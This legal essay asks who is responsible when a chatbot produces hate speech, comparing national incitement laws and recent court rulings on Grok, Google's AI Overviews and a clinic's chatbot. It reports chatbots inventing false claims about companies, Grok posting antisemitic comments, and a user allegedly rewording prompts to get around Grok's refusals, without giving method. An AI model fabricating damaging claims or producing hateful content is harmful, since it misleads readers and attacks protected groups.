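# Who is the speaker when a chatbot writes hate speech: how laws made for human speakers apply to generated text

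## What hate speech laws forbid, and how a chatbot reply comes about

Hate speech laws forbid expression that attacks people, or incites others to hate them, because they belong to a protected group such as an ethnic or religious minority. Most are criminal laws, and legislators wrote nearly all of them for people who speak, write, print or broadcast. A chatbot is a program that answers requests in ordinary language, with text that a language model generates for each request. When a chatbot produces a hateful text at someone's request, the person who asked (the user) did not write the sentences, the program that generated them is not a person, and the company that offers the chatbot to the public (the provider) usually knew nothing of the request. This leaves doubt about whose expression the text is, which is seldom the case with a handwritten leaflet.

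"Hate speech" has no settled definition. *Hasskriminalität im Internet* (Janssen and Hefendehl, 2024), lecture notes from the University of Freiburg, presents two. One starts from the speaker's intention and treats hate speech as the verbal expression of hatred. Under the other, from the linguist Anatol Stefanowitsch, words are hate speech if a noticeable part of the language community understands them as degrading to a group. Generated text can plainly meet Stefanowitsch's definition whether or not a machine can hate, while the intention-based definition requires a speaker with an attitude. Criminal codes mostly avoid the term and instead contain narrower offences, such as stirring up racial hatred, each with its own conditions.

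### The international base

Article 20(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a 1966 United Nations treaty, obliges states to prohibit by law any advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence (quoted in Hamad-Najjar, *Incitation à la haine*). Article 4 of the International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination (ICERD) goes further and requires states to punish the spreading of ideas based on racial superiority or hatred. The free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 complains that the interpretation of these provisions has caused much confusion and often led to national bans that are too vague and broad.

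EU Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA requires member states to punish public incitement to violence or hatred against groups defined by race, colour, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin, or against individual members of such groups. German law at the time expressly mentioned only segments of the population, not individuals. *Revising section 130 of the Criminal Code*, by the Berlin anti-discrimination organisation BUG, attributes the law's later rewording to this gap. The Framework Decision also requires that companies be liable when someone in a leading position commits the offence for the company's benefit.

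The United States has no general hate speech offence. The First Amendment protects even openly racist speech, unless it falls under a narrow exception such as a true threat or incitement to imminent lawless action.

### Four national laws

The British offences are in Part III of the *Public Order Act 1986* (1986); sections 18 to 21 ceased to apply in Scotland in April 2024, when a separate Scottish act took over. Germany's offence is *Volksverhetzung*, roughly "incitement of the people", in section 130 of its Criminal Code. In *Antisemitische Volksverhetzung*, Hoven and Witting (2024) criticise the wording given below, which took effect in December 2022, and propose a new one. The French press law of 1881 opens by declaring printing and bookselling free, and its incitement offence is in the seventh paragraph of Article 24 (Legifrance, *Loi du 29 juillet 1881 sur la liberté de la presse*,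 2018). Canada's offences are in section 319 of the *Criminal Code* (Government of Canada, 1985), most recently amended in 2026.

| Law | Core wording (German and French in translation) | Protected groups | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, Public Order Act 1986, ss. 18 and 19 | Using "threatening, abusive or insulting words or behaviour", or publishing or distributing written material of that kind, with intent to stir up racial hatred or where such hatred is likely to result | Groups defined by colour, race, nationality (including citizenship) or ethnic or national origins | 7 years |
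| Germany, Criminal Code, s. 130(1) | In a manner capable of disturbing the public peace, inciting hatred or calling for violent or arbitrary measures; or attacking human dignity by insulting, maliciously disparaging or defaming | National, racial, religious or ethnic groups, parts of the population, and individuals because they belong to one of these | 5 years |
| Germany, Criminal Code, s. 130(2) | Disseminating content of that kind or making it available to the public or to a minor; producing, obtaining or stocking it for such use | As above | 3 years |
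| France, press law of 1881, Art. 24, seventh paragraph | Provoking discrimination, hatred or violence by one of the public means listed in Article 23 | Persons or groups, because of their origin or because they do or do not belong to an ethnic group, nation, race or religion | 1 year and a fine of €45,000 |
| Canada, Criminal Code, s. 319(1) | Inciting hatred by statements in a public place, where a breach of the peace is likely to follow | "Identifiable" groups, defined by colour, race, religion, national or ethnic origin, sex, disability and other grounds | 2 years |
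| Canada, Criminal Code, s. 319(2) | Communicating statements "other than in private conversation" and thereby wilfully promoting hatred | As above | 2 years |

### The elements of the offence

Lawyers divide an offence into elements, and a single missing element can end a case. Hoven and Witting evaluated the files of more than 300 German incitement proceedings from 2016 to 2021. Prosecutors had dropped many of these proceedings even though the files documented hateful content.

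The expression has to attack people as members of a protected group. Janssen and Hefendehl report a 2018 case in which a Facebook user had called for violence against refugee children accused of stealing cherries. The Higher Regional Court of Karlsruhe saw no offence under section 130(1), because the user had tied his demand to what the children had done and not to their ethnic origin. In 2020 the court in Cologne counted women as a "part of the population". Coded language also causes difficulties. German prosecutors dropped a case over a post about poisoned wells, an accusation levelled at Jews for centuries, because the post did not expressly name them. Hoven and Witting find that decision unconvincing. British law has a separate offence of stirring up religious hatred, created in 2006. A textbook from Oxford University Press explains that it covers only threatening words or material, and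 only where the offender intends to stir up such hatred.

The content has to be serious enough. Under Canada's code, only an "intense and extreme" emotion counts as hatred, and it must have a clear link to detesting or vilifying people. The code adds that a statement does not promote hatred merely because it humiliates or offends. In Britain, insulting material can be enough if it is intended or likely to stir up racial hatred. None of the four laws requires proof that a reader came to hate anyone. In France, *Amendement n° 1471* (Belhaddad, Zitouni and Ahamada, 2021) proposed adding the words "and thereby engendered a feeling of rejection" to the offence, but the National Assembly rejected it.

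A person must also do something with the content, and German law distinguishes two kinds of act in a way that matters for generated text. Section 130(1) presupposes a personal statement by the offender, as Hoven and Witting explain, whereas section 130(2) punishes a person for making hateful content available, whoever it comes from. If the distributor adopts the content by presenting it as their own view (*sich zu eigen machen*), the heavier offence in section 130(1) applies instead, so a person can become the speaker of words that someone else wrote.

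These laws cover text on a screen even if a machine composed it. Germany replaced "writings" with "content" in 2021, and Janssen and Hefendehl point out that the new term includes whatever people transmit by information technology, stored or not. Canada's definition of "statements" covers words recorded electronically, and Britain's "written material" includes any visible representation. The difficulty is identifying the offender, because the German offence begins with "whoever", the British one with "a person who" and the Canadian one with "every one who". The program itself cannot be the defendant in Britain or Germany, but a company can be in Britain, where *Part III Racial Hatred* also makes directors and managers liable if they consented to the company's offence or connived at it. German criminal law punishes only natural persons, so a prosecutor there would have to name an individual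 at the provider.

Most of these offences also require some publicity, though how much varies by country. They require a mental element too, meaning that the offender acts with intention, knowledge or recklessness. This ranges from Canada's requirement that the offender act "wilfully" to the British rule that a likelihood of racial hatred can be enough, even without intent to cause it.

### How a reply comes about

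A chatbot's reply is the result of several steps, and different people control them.

To train a chatbot, a developer feeds a neural network a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the network until it predicts well which token (a word or a piece of a word) follows the tokens before it. The text includes both propaganda and scholarship about propaganda. In a second round, the developer's staff and contractors write model answers or rate the network's own answers, and the developer adjusts the network to make answers of the preferred kind more probable. Nobody enters the sentences that the chatbot will later produce in either round. Refusals come largely from the second round. A provider normally has a refusal policy, a set of rules on which requests the model should decline, and training is one way to carry it out.

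The developer and the provider are often the same company. When they are not, the provider starts with a finished model and controls it mainly through the system prompt, instructions that precede every conversation and that the user usually does not see. The provider may use the prompt to give the chatbot a name and a tone, restrict it to certain subjects, or tell it to be provocative. The provider may also let the model search the web, in which case strangers' text enters the reply too.

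Then the user writes the request. It may leave nearly all the content to the chatbot, as "Write a leaflet about the town" does, or it may be a page of instructions that dictates every argument and leaves open little except the phrasing. The user can also paste in documents, ask for changes, or have the chatbot try again until the result suits them.

From all this text the model calculates a score for each possible next token, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

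p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary, and T is the "temperature", a number that the provider sets or lets the user set. If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, their probabilities are about 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 they are about 88% and 12%, so a lower temperature favours the more likely token. The software then draws one token at random using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next. The same request can therefore produce a harmless reply one time and a hateful one another time, although nobody has changed anything.

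The provider can filter the reply before it appears, typically with another model that classifies text as permitted or not. The provider also decides whether the reply appears in a private window or on a public page.

The developer shapes the general probabilities of words, the provider shifts them for its product, the user shifts them again for one conversation, and a random draw picks the words. Normally, no human reads the text before the user does. A user who runs a downloaded model at home also takes on the provider's role and can leave out the filter.

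### Author, publisher, host and tool

Older ways of spreading text have left the law with several roles that it could assign to those involved.

An author determines what a text says. Tahra Ahmed, whose case the Oxford University Press textbook describes, was sentenced to 11 months in prison in 2022 for material she had posted on Facebook. She chose what to say there, so convicting her required no theory of authorship. She was also the publisher, because she made the material public herself.

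A publisher makes a text available to others and is responsible for it as if it were their own. The chairman of the far-right party Der III. Weg had an election poster made calling for the Greens to be hanged, and had it put up in at least 20 places in Bavaria and Saxony. In October 2023, the Bavarian Supreme Regional Court held him responsible as a principal offender. According to Janssen and Hefendehl, the court relied on three facts, none of which depends on who thought up the words: he chaired the party, the posters named him as the person responsible under press law, and the permit to put them up was addressed to him.

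A host stores or carries what other people have written, and is liable only under certain conditions, usually if it has received notice and failed to act. Facebook was the host of Ahmed's material. The maker of a tool is not liable for what others write with it, and the clearest example of a tool is a word processor.

British law divides some of these roles more finely. For a broadcast containing racially inflammatory material, the *Public Order Act 1986* lists the company providing the service, the producer or director, and the person who used the words as possible offenders, and gives each defences suited to what they could know or prevent. For a play, it makes the people who present or direct the performance liable, but not an actor merely for performing the part. One could read this as a precedent for dividing responsibility for a chatbot's reply, though the Act assigns each of these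 roles to someone who can stand trial, and no such person composes a chatbot's sentences.

### One leaflet, four cases

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a leaflet urging a town's residents to drive out a local minority, and the model writes it.

In case A the user keeps the leaflet and nobody else reads it. Hate speech laws mostly don't cover such a text, but case A may already be criminal under two provisions if the user plans to spread the leaflet. *Part III Racial Hatred* makes it an offence to possess racially inflammatory material with a view to its publication, by oneself or by another. German law, in the wording that Hoven and Witting reprint, punishes anyone who produces or stocks such content in order to disseminate it or to enable another person to do so. It is also unclear who "produces" the leaflet under the German provision, since one can argue that the user did by ordering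 it, or that the provider did by running the machine that wrote it. Enabling another person's use sounds like what the provider does, but the provision requires that the producer act for that purpose.

In case B the user prints the leaflet and hands it out in the street. This makes the user a distributor under both British and German law, regardless of who composed the text. The user probably also adopts the text by handing it out as a personal appeal, and so becomes its speaker under section 130(1). Whether the provider shares the responsibility remains open.

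In case C, the chatbot posts the leaflet as a public reply. Some chatbots work inside social networks and answer publicly when a user addresses them in a thread. The user's request triggers the publication, but the provider connected the model to the public page, and no person reads the text before it appears.

In case D the user asked only for a history of the town, and the model itself added the call to drive out the minority. The British rules on plays address a similar situation. An actor who departs from the director's instructions without reasonable excuse is treated, for this offence, as having directed the performance, so the actor can be held responsible for the departure. In case D the departure came from a model, and the only people a court could turn to are a user who wanted something else and a provider whose instructions may well have forbidden it.

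## The view that the provider is the speaker

In case D, where the user never asked for the hateful passage, the provider is the obvious candidate to hold responsible. One view goes further and treats the provider as the speaker of everything its chatbot writes. On this view, a reply is the company's own statement, like a press release, even though no employee wrote or read it. Vetrugno (2026) writes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that any company placing a generative system between itself and the public "now owns what that system says".

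This view has a good deal in its favor. The provider trains the model or picks one that another company has trained. It writes the system prompt, puts its brand on the answers and presents them as worth believing. If the chatbot keeps producing a harmful text, only the provider can retrain it, change its instructions or add a filter, while a user can do little more than ask again. The law also does not generally require speakers to have thought up their own words. The chairman of Der III. Weg was held responsible for his party's posters regardless of who had invented the slogan. Finally, if the provider is not responsible for the leaflet in case D, probably nobody is.

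German civil courts decided several cases on this question between September 2025 and June 2026. None of them was about hate speech.

### Own statements and adopted ones

Under German civil law, people whose rights are violated can demand that the "interferer" (*Störer*) stop. A direct interferer causes the violation by its own conduct. An indirect interferer contributes to it through a voluntary act, for example by supporting someone else's conduct, and need not know that this violates anyone's rights. In its judgment on Google, LG München I (2026), one of Munich's two regional courts (*Landgericht*, LG), explains that neither has to be at fault.

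Whether a company is a direct or an indirect interferer determines when it has to act. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, treats search engines as indirect interferers for the pages they link to. They don't have to check those pages in advance, and must act only when a specific notice makes them aware of an obvious violation. A direct interferer has to act without waiting for such a notice.

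A company is a direct interferer if the content is its own or if it has adopted someone else's. In a 2018 case about Google's search results, the Federal Court of Justice held that a company adopts content if it has recognisably taken responsibility for it. The court judges this from the point of view of a reasonable average user who considers all the circumstances. It also urged caution in assuming that a company identifies with other people's content.

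The doctrine of adoption thus applied to text written by someone else, such as a linked article. A chatbot's reply has no human author outside the company, unless the user counts as one. To hold the provider liable, a court can extend adoption to cover the reply or treat the reply as the provider's own statement from the start, and German courts have done both.

### The post on Grok's account

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own account on the social network X, where it replies publicly to users who address it, as in case C. On 6 August 2025 the account answered a German user with a list of institutions that supposedly depended heavily on state money. The list included Campact, a campaigning association, with the remark that a high share of its funds came from the federal budget. The post cited a television news programme and parliamentary reports. Campact is in fact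 funded by private donations, according to heise online's news report on the case, *LG Hamburg*.

Campact asked the regional court in Hamburg for an injunction, arguing that the false claim violated its personality right, which for an association mainly protects its reputation. Because the claim was damaging in its context, xAI had to show that it was true, but the company offered nothing on this point when given the opportunity to respond. On 23 September 2025, the court prohibited the claim without an oral hearing, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG Hamburg, 2025).

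The court held that it made no difference that an AI had written the post. Users would not discount the account's posts because they were generated, and would give them particular weight because the chatbot described its answers as fact-based. The court also held that xAI was responsible for the account as its operator, and had "at any rate" adopted the statements by presenting them there.

The order contains little else on adoption. The court left open, with the words "at any rate", whether the post had been xAI's own statement all along, and it did not discuss the Federal Court of Justice's call for caution. It also had no defence on the facts to consider. The order is interim, the legal database that published it lists its finality as unknown, and heise online reported that the main proceedings were still to come. The order is weak authority, though its result is easy to accept for a public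 account that bears the product's name and that only the company can run.

### Google's AI Overviews

The Munich case produced much fuller reasoning. It concerned AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's search engine generates and shows above the usual links. In January 2026, two searches for a publishing house together with the German word for "scam" each produced an overview that began with "Yes". One included the claim that the publisher was known for dubious business practices, and both linked it to companies that lure customers into subscriptions. The publisher had nothing to do with those companies. Google's autocomplete had suggested "scam" to anyone who typed in the publisher's name.

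The publisher and a subsidiary complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process the complaint at that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still returned a similar text, and two weeks later Google asked for further information. The two companies then sought an injunction, alleging a violation of their personality rights.

Google argued that the overviews were not its statements. It said that it ran a search engine that automatically displayed other people's information, which it did not adopt, so it was liable only after notice of an obvious violation. It also argued that users could see from the links where the content came from and knew not to trust AI blindly, and that there was no danger of repetition because the text had since changed.

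On 28 May 2026 LG München I rejected nearly all of this and held Google liable as a direct interferer. The court first pointed to the form of the overview, which answered the search query with a yes, arranged its findings under headings that appeared on none of the linked pages, and ended with advice on what to do. The most important factor for the court was that the overview contained claims found in none of the sources. The first source cited, an article by a law firm, did not mention the publisher. The court concluded that Google had to accept the results as its own because it had introduced the AI, offered it to users, and was the only one able to influence its algorithms.

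The Munich court then explained why older decisions in favour of search engines did not help Google. The Federal Court of Justice had not required search engines to check content in advance, because nobody could find their way around the internet without them and because they had no contact with the people who wrote the pages they list. The Munich court considered overviews a convenience, since the links already make the mass of data usable. Google can also compare an overview with its sources without contacting anyone. A 2013 decision on autocomplete had made Google liable only after it was notified, but the Munich court distinguished it because autocomplete suggests a question while an overview gives an answer.

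The court rejected Google's point about sceptical users by applying a rule from press law. Under that rule, a newspaper is liable for a front page that makes a complete statement, even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page. The court found that the overview was also complete in itself and carried no warning that it might be unreliable. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, a commentary by a German law firm, says that overviews now end with a small grey note that they may include mistakes, and doubts that such a note is enough. The note would do even less for hate speech, because a warning about mistakes concerns facts, and a reader of a call to drive out a minority would not take it as a sign that the company rejects the call.

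The court also refused Google the protection that the EU's Digital Services Act gives to hosts, because Google had not acted merely as a host. The publisher could not sue the owners of the linked pages, since they had never made the false claims. The court worried that if Google had to react only to obvious violations, people harmed by less obvious falsehoods would have no effective remedy.

The judgment is less strict on one point than it first appears. The court said one might consider making a duty to check depend on notice, but it did not decide the question because the publisher had given notice. It refused only to limit the duty to obvious violations. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm analysis that criticizes the ruling, suggests that this duty may matter more to search companies in the end than whose statement the overview is.

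The injunction is provisional. Google had a month to appeal to the higher regional court, and TCI Law did not know whether it had.

### A contrary ruling from Berlin

Vetrugno sees the German courts converging on holding the provider liable, but four days after the Munich judgment, a regional court in Berlin ruled for Google. A perfume company had objected that AI Overviews and Google's separate AI Mode listed cheap imitations of its brands. It argued that Google was using its trademarks and had adopted the generated texts by placing them prominently in its search results.

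LG Berlin II (2026) dismissed the application on 1 June 2026. It held that a reasonably attentive user does not expect Google to write its own content and recognises the generated text as a new format for search results. In the court's view, Google need not distance itself from the text, even if the AI did not expressly refer to its sources. The court also held that Google does not steer the content, because what appears depends on which pages published by others fit the query according to patterns the AI has recognised.

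Part of the conflict comes from the different laws. A company infringes an EU trademark only if it uses the sign in its own commercial communication, which is a narrower test than whether it has damaged someone's reputation. The perfume company also did not complain that the AI had made anything up, whereas invention was the main issue in Munich. Still, the two courts disagree about facts that both considered important. The Munich court held that the provider controls the text through its algorithms and that readers take it as an answer from Google, while the Berlin court held that the provider controls only the technology and that readers see a digest of other people's pages.

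Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach and warns that treating every output as the provider's statement would encourage overly restrictive moderation. It also cites the EU's non-binding code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content, which does not attribute everything a model produces to its provider. This second argument is weak, because a code can cover labelling and documentation without settling who is liable for a false statement.

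The Berlin reasoning would be of limited use to a provider for most hateful texts. It depends on the AI summarising third-party pages and showing this with links. A chatbot that writes a leaflet without searching the web has no such pages to link to, only its training data, and readers cannot trace a sentence back to that.

A Frankfurt court took an intermediate position in September 2025. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court accepted in principle that a false AI overview could be unlawful, but dismissed the claim because the overview was not false.

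### The clinic's chatbot

In the cases so far, the defendant had built its own model. The defendant before the Higher Regional Court of Hamm was Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company whose website had a chatbot to answer patients' questions and book appointments. In April 2025 someone asked it whether the two doctors who manage the company, known on social media as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot answered that they were, which was false, and two of the three specialist titles it gave them do not exist. A consumer association sued under the law against unfair competition, which prohibits misleading advertising.

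Aesthetify's defence attributed the answers to the chatbot itself. The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously on the basis of probabilities, so no human had decided what it would answer. It also said that an outside firm had developed the chatbot and trained it only on correct material, and that nobody could have foreseen the error.

The court ruled against Aesthetify on 12 May 2026. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the company would be responsible even if the chatbot had received only correct data. The judges regarded the chatbot as a technical means by which the company communicated with its patients, not as a third party. As evidence of control, they noted that the false answers stopped after the complaint, when Aesthetify had the chatbot instructed to answer neutrally when asked about specialists and added a filter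 that blocked the word. The judges conceded that no human had intended the individual answer, but they considered the company's decision to use the chatbot in this form sufficient.

The Hamm court treated the answers as the company's own commercial conduct, so it did not need to find that the company had adopted them. It also held the business that deployed the chatbot responsible and did not let it shift the blame to the developer. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) notes that a 2024 Canadian decision likewise refused to treat a company's chatbot as a third party. A California law enacted in 2025 bars defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, though they may still dispute that the harm was foreseeable.

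The questions in the Hamm case were neutral, so the court left open whether the result would be different if a user had provoked the wrong answer with a loaded question. This matters more for hate speech than for doctors' titles, because a request for a hateful leaflet is very loaded.

Because the legal questions were new, the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. The judgment was not final in June 2026, according to CMS.

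### Song lyrics and simple prompts

In *GEMA v OpenAI*, decided on 11 November 2025, the regional court that later ruled against Google directly addressed whether the provider or the user is responsible for a chatbot's output. GEMA, which manages rights for composers and lyricists, had sued because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs when asked for them. OpenAI argued, among other things, that users produce the outputs with their prompts and are therefore responsible for any copying.

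The court disagreed, finding that simple prompts had been enough to obtain the lyrics. OpenAI had selected the training data, trained the models on it and designed the architecture that allowed them to memorise it, so its models determined what appeared on the screen. The judgment was open to appeal when the court delivered it.

One can read this as support for the provider's responsibility in general, but memorised lyrics are a special case. They were already in the model, and the prompt only retrieved them, whereas a leaflet against the minority of a particular town did not exist until the user asked for it. The emphasis on simple prompts also suggests that the provider's responsibility decreases as the user contributes more. A user who types "write a leaflet about the town" contributes as little as the people who asked for lyrics, but a user who dictates every argument contributes most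 of what makes the text hateful.

### From an injunction to a conviction

These rulings could help a prosecutor. The German courts were not persuaded by the argument that a text has no responsible speaker because a machine generated it. They also identified the company behind a public account as the one that puts the text before readers. This fits the German offence of making hateful content available, section 130(2), so in case C a prosecutor might not have to prove that the provider was the speaker. Whether the provider was the speaker would matter again under section 130(1), where criminal lawyers use the same term for adoption as the Hamburg court did.

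Many other features of civil law do not carry over to criminal law. LG München I could grant an injunction ordering Google to stop without asking what anyone there knew. A conviction for incitement requires the mental element, and in Germany an individual, not the company, must have had it. Claimants in interim proceedings only have to make their case credible, and in both Hamburg and Munich the provider had to show that damaging claims were true. At a criminal trial, by contrast, the prosecution has to prove every element of the offence.

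A criminal court cannot rely on the Munich court's concern about a gap in protection. Article 103(2) of the German constitution requires the law to define an offence before the act, and courts may not extend an offence by analogy to a case that seems equally deserving of punishment. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that long-standing general law, including criminal law, can govern AI without new statutes. The German cases support his view quite well for civil liability, since the courts applied provisions much older than chatbots, but criminal courts do not have the same freedom to adapt old rules.

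The Munich court also said that Google can in principle invoke freedom of expression. But it gave less weight to the claim that the publisher was dubious, because the claim came from an algorithm and not from anyone's conviction. This reasoning weakens the constitutional defence of a provider accused of spreading hatred. It could also help the provider, because if nobody held the opinion, it is harder to say that somebody expressed hatred through it.

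A civil injunction would not always be available as a substitute either. The two companies in the Munich case could sue because the overview named them. A leaflet against a whole minority may name nobody, and it is then unclear who could claim that the text violates their own rights. The closest criminal test so far is a French investigation of X that covers Holocaust denial posted by Grok.

### Liability for words nobody intended

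In *Large Libel Models?* (2023), an article on defamation, the American legal scholar Eugene Volokh explains how a company can be liable for output that no human intended, even when liability depends on a state of mind. American defamation law requires some degree of fault. Public figures have to show that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, while for private individuals negligence can be enough. Because a language model knows nothing in the legal sense, Volokh looks at the company's state of mind instead, and at a different time from when the words appear.

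He describes two ways a company can be at fault. In the first, the person accused tells the company that its chatbot is producing a particular false accusation, and the company does nothing to block it. From then on, its fault is like that of a publisher who keeps selling a book after learning that a passage is false. The second is negligent design. A company may be careless if it releases a model that predictably invents quotations without building in a check that the quotations exist. The carelessness lies in decisions that engineers and managers made long before the user typed anything.

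Two practising lawyers reach a similar position in Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025). They expect courts to ask whether a company was reckless in designing, training or deploying the model, or failed to correct it after being notified of a problem. They also report that most American suits of this kind had been dismissed or quietly settled, so little case law supported the theory at the time.

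Volokh's argument shows that there can be liability without a human who meant the sentence, but it applies only partly to hate speech. The German and Canadian offences require more than carelessness, so negligent design is not enough for liability. Notice is a better basis, because a provider that has seen what its chatbot posts can no longer plead ignorance, although that knowledge may not amount to the intent these offences require. Notice is also harder to act on for hate speech than for defamation. A false accusation against a named person stays recognisable when the wording changes, and a filter can look for the name, but hatred against a group can take so many forms that a notice about one text is less useful for identifying the next.

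### A text made to order

Whether a provider has adopted a text depends on how the text looks to its readers. Readers of Grok's account see a post under the name of xAI's product, in the same form as any other speaker's post. In case A the only reader is the user, who has just asked for the leaflet and knows why it is on the screen. This user would be unlikely to conclude that the company wants the minority driven out of town. The Federal Court of Justice uses the standard of a reasonable user and calls for caution, so under its test the provider has probably not adopted the leaflet. If the user prints the leaflet and hands it out, as in case B, passers-by will see no sign of the provider.

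Defenders of provider liability can reply that the Munich overview was also generated for a single search, one that included the word "scam", and the court still called it Google's own statement. The case does suggest that a private window or a leading query does not always relieve the provider of liability. But the searcher in Munich wanted to know whether something was true, and the overview stated that it was. A user who orders a leaflet wants a draft to use as their own speech, and that draft need not count as a claim the provider is making to the user.

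The argument for the provider as speaker therefore depends more on what the user asked for than on whether the exchange is private. If someone asks a chatbot whether the minority is dangerous and it replies that they are criminals who should be driven out, the Munich reasoning fits, even if nobody else sees the reply. It fits badly when the chatbot writes a leaflet to the user's specifications. In case D, nobody asked for the call to drive people out, so the objection does not apply.

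## The view that the user is the author and the model a tool

Someone who asks a chatbot for a leaflet against a minority has decided that the leaflet should exist, whom it should attack and what it should demand. On the tool view, the user is therefore its author, however little of the text they typed, and the provider is no more involved in it than a pen manufacturer is in a threatening letter. This view suits criminal law in one respect, because it identifies a human being who wanted the text. How convincing the view is depends on which older way of producing text a chatbot resembles.

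### Word processors, presses and ghostwriters

A word processor has no aims and does nothing until someone uses it, and its maker normally doesn't know what people write with it. Similarly, a chatbot has no evident wish to harm a minority, and its provider rarely reads conversations as they happen. But a person who types a leaflet writes every sentence of it, apart from a corrected spelling or a suggested word, whereas a chatbot can turn one line from its user into a page of arguments the user had never thought of.

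A printing press copies text that someone has already written. Comparing a chatbot to a press makes sense when a user pastes in a hateful speech and asks for a translation, but the comparison fits poorly when the model composes the speech. Even a printer is liable under the French press law of 1881 if neither a publisher nor an author can be held responsible.

The closest comparison is a hired ghostwriter. The client gives a few instructions and the ghostwriter finds the words, but the audience still holds the client responsible for the speech. However, the client becomes the speaker by delivering it, so a discarded draft is not the client's statement. The comparison therefore supports holding the user responsible much more in case B, where the user hands out the leaflet, than in case A, where it stays on the user's screen. A human ghostwriter who knows what the speech is for may also be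 guilty of assisting the offence. When a model writes the text, there is no such accomplice, and the provider usually did not know about the request.

American free speech law also raises the question of whose rights the state restricts when it restricts generated text. In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal obstacles to restricting dangerous AI, Mark and Scher (2025) expect courts to protect such text as the user's speech, not the model's. They compare it with spending on political campaigns, which the Supreme Court protects because it amplifies somebody's views. They see the user's degree of control as the main difference between a model and other expressive tools. A painter directs each brush stroke, but a model may return something far from what the user requested, and users may have even less control as models become more capable. They note that burning a flag can be protected expression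 while accidentally dropping one into a fire is not, but they doubt that a court would accept that a user had generated speech "unintentionally".

That conclusion is easier to defend when it gives the user a right than when it exposes them to punishment. If a court readily attributes a text to the user under the First Amendment, the state has to leave the text alone. Doing the same in a hate speech trial could convict someone for a sentence they never wanted.

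### Berg and Suzor before the Australian tribunal

An expert witness for X argued for a strong version of the tool view in Australia in July 2025. The country's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, had sent X a notice in March 2024 asking what the platform was doing about terrorist and violent extremist material. X challenged the notice before the Administrative Review Tribunal. The week before the hearing, Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic comments over 16 hours, according to The Guardian's *AI chatbot ‘MechaHitler’ could be making content considered violent extremism* (2025).

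Chris Berg, an economics professor at RMIT University, testified for X that it was wrong to assume that a language model can produce terrorist or violent extremist content. He argued that whether content belongs in that category depends critically on the intent of the user who prompts the model. Nicolas Suzor, a law professor at Queensland University of Technology who testified for the regulator, disagreed. He said that chatbots could well have a role in producing such material and that Grok had just produced content that met the definitions. He also found intent outside the prompt, saying that human influence on AI goes "all the way down" and citing Musk's efforts to make Grok "stop being woke".

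Berg's position means that the same words could be extremist when a propagandist asks for them and not when a novelist does. Criminal lawyers are used to such distinctions, but the distinctions are much less useful to a regulator asking how a platform deals with harmful posts, because a moderator can see the post but not what the user had in mind. The recent events also counted against Berg's position, and he conceded that Grok had "gone a bit off the rails". xAI had blamed "deprecated code" that made Grok susceptible to X users' posts, including extremist ones. If that explanation is right, the intentions of the people prompting Grok cannot fully account for its replies.

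Suzor's evidence is also incomplete. He showed that people at the company influenced what Grok wrote, but not that they intended a particular text. For example, someone can want a less "woke" chatbot without wanting it to praise Hitler.

The tribunal did not have to choose between the two experts. According to the regulator, eSafety, the main issue was whether the Commissioner had the power to ask questions and to frame them around a particular subtopic, such as terrorist and violent extremist material. The tribunal found that she could ask questions but had to frame them by reference to the Basic Online Safety Expectations, a set of government standards for online services. The regulator's summary of the decision contains no finding on whose intent makes generated text extremist, so it does not show that the tribunal endorsed either expert's view.

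### xAI sues a user

A year later, xAI took the same position as Berg in a lawsuit. Reuters' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026) reports that on 14 July 2026 the company sued a South Carolina man in a federal court in Texas for breaching its terms of service. It alleges that he used Grok to make child sexual abuse material. The suit does not concern hate speech, but in it a provider states unusually clearly who it thinks is responsible for output.

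In the complaint, xAI calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control", as quoted in Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026). The document opens with a post in which Musk warned that people who make illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences "as if they upload illegal content". This comparison treats a picture that xAI's system produced as if the user had supplied it.

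xAI says that the man opened several accounts under false identities and wrote misleading prompts to get around Grok's safeguards. When Grok refused, he allegedly kept changing his prompts and trying again. The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026) points out that this account moves responsibility from the system to the person at the keyboard. If the allegation is true, his persistence is good evidence that he wanted the result. But the refusals make the word "neutral" harder to defend. A word processor does not decline to type a sentence. By having its product refuse some requests, xAI has made choices about content, and a court may reasonably ask why those choices did not prevent the images.

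Tech Brew compares the suit with one Microsoft brought in 2024 against a group it accused of stealing access keys and hacking an image generator, but there is no evidence that xAI's defendant hacked anything. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) objects that xAI is suing a customer for using its tool in a way the company made possible, after Musk publicly promoted the craze for editing people into bikinis. The objection does not excuse the user, but it makes it harder to argue that he alone was responsible.

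People suing xAI describe Grok's role very differently. According to a *Class Action Complaint* (2026) filed in January, an X user only had to tag Grok's account and ask it to manipulate someone else's picture, and Grok would do so and post the result publicly. The tool view is weakest here, as in case C, because even a user who dictated every detail did not operate the account that published the result.

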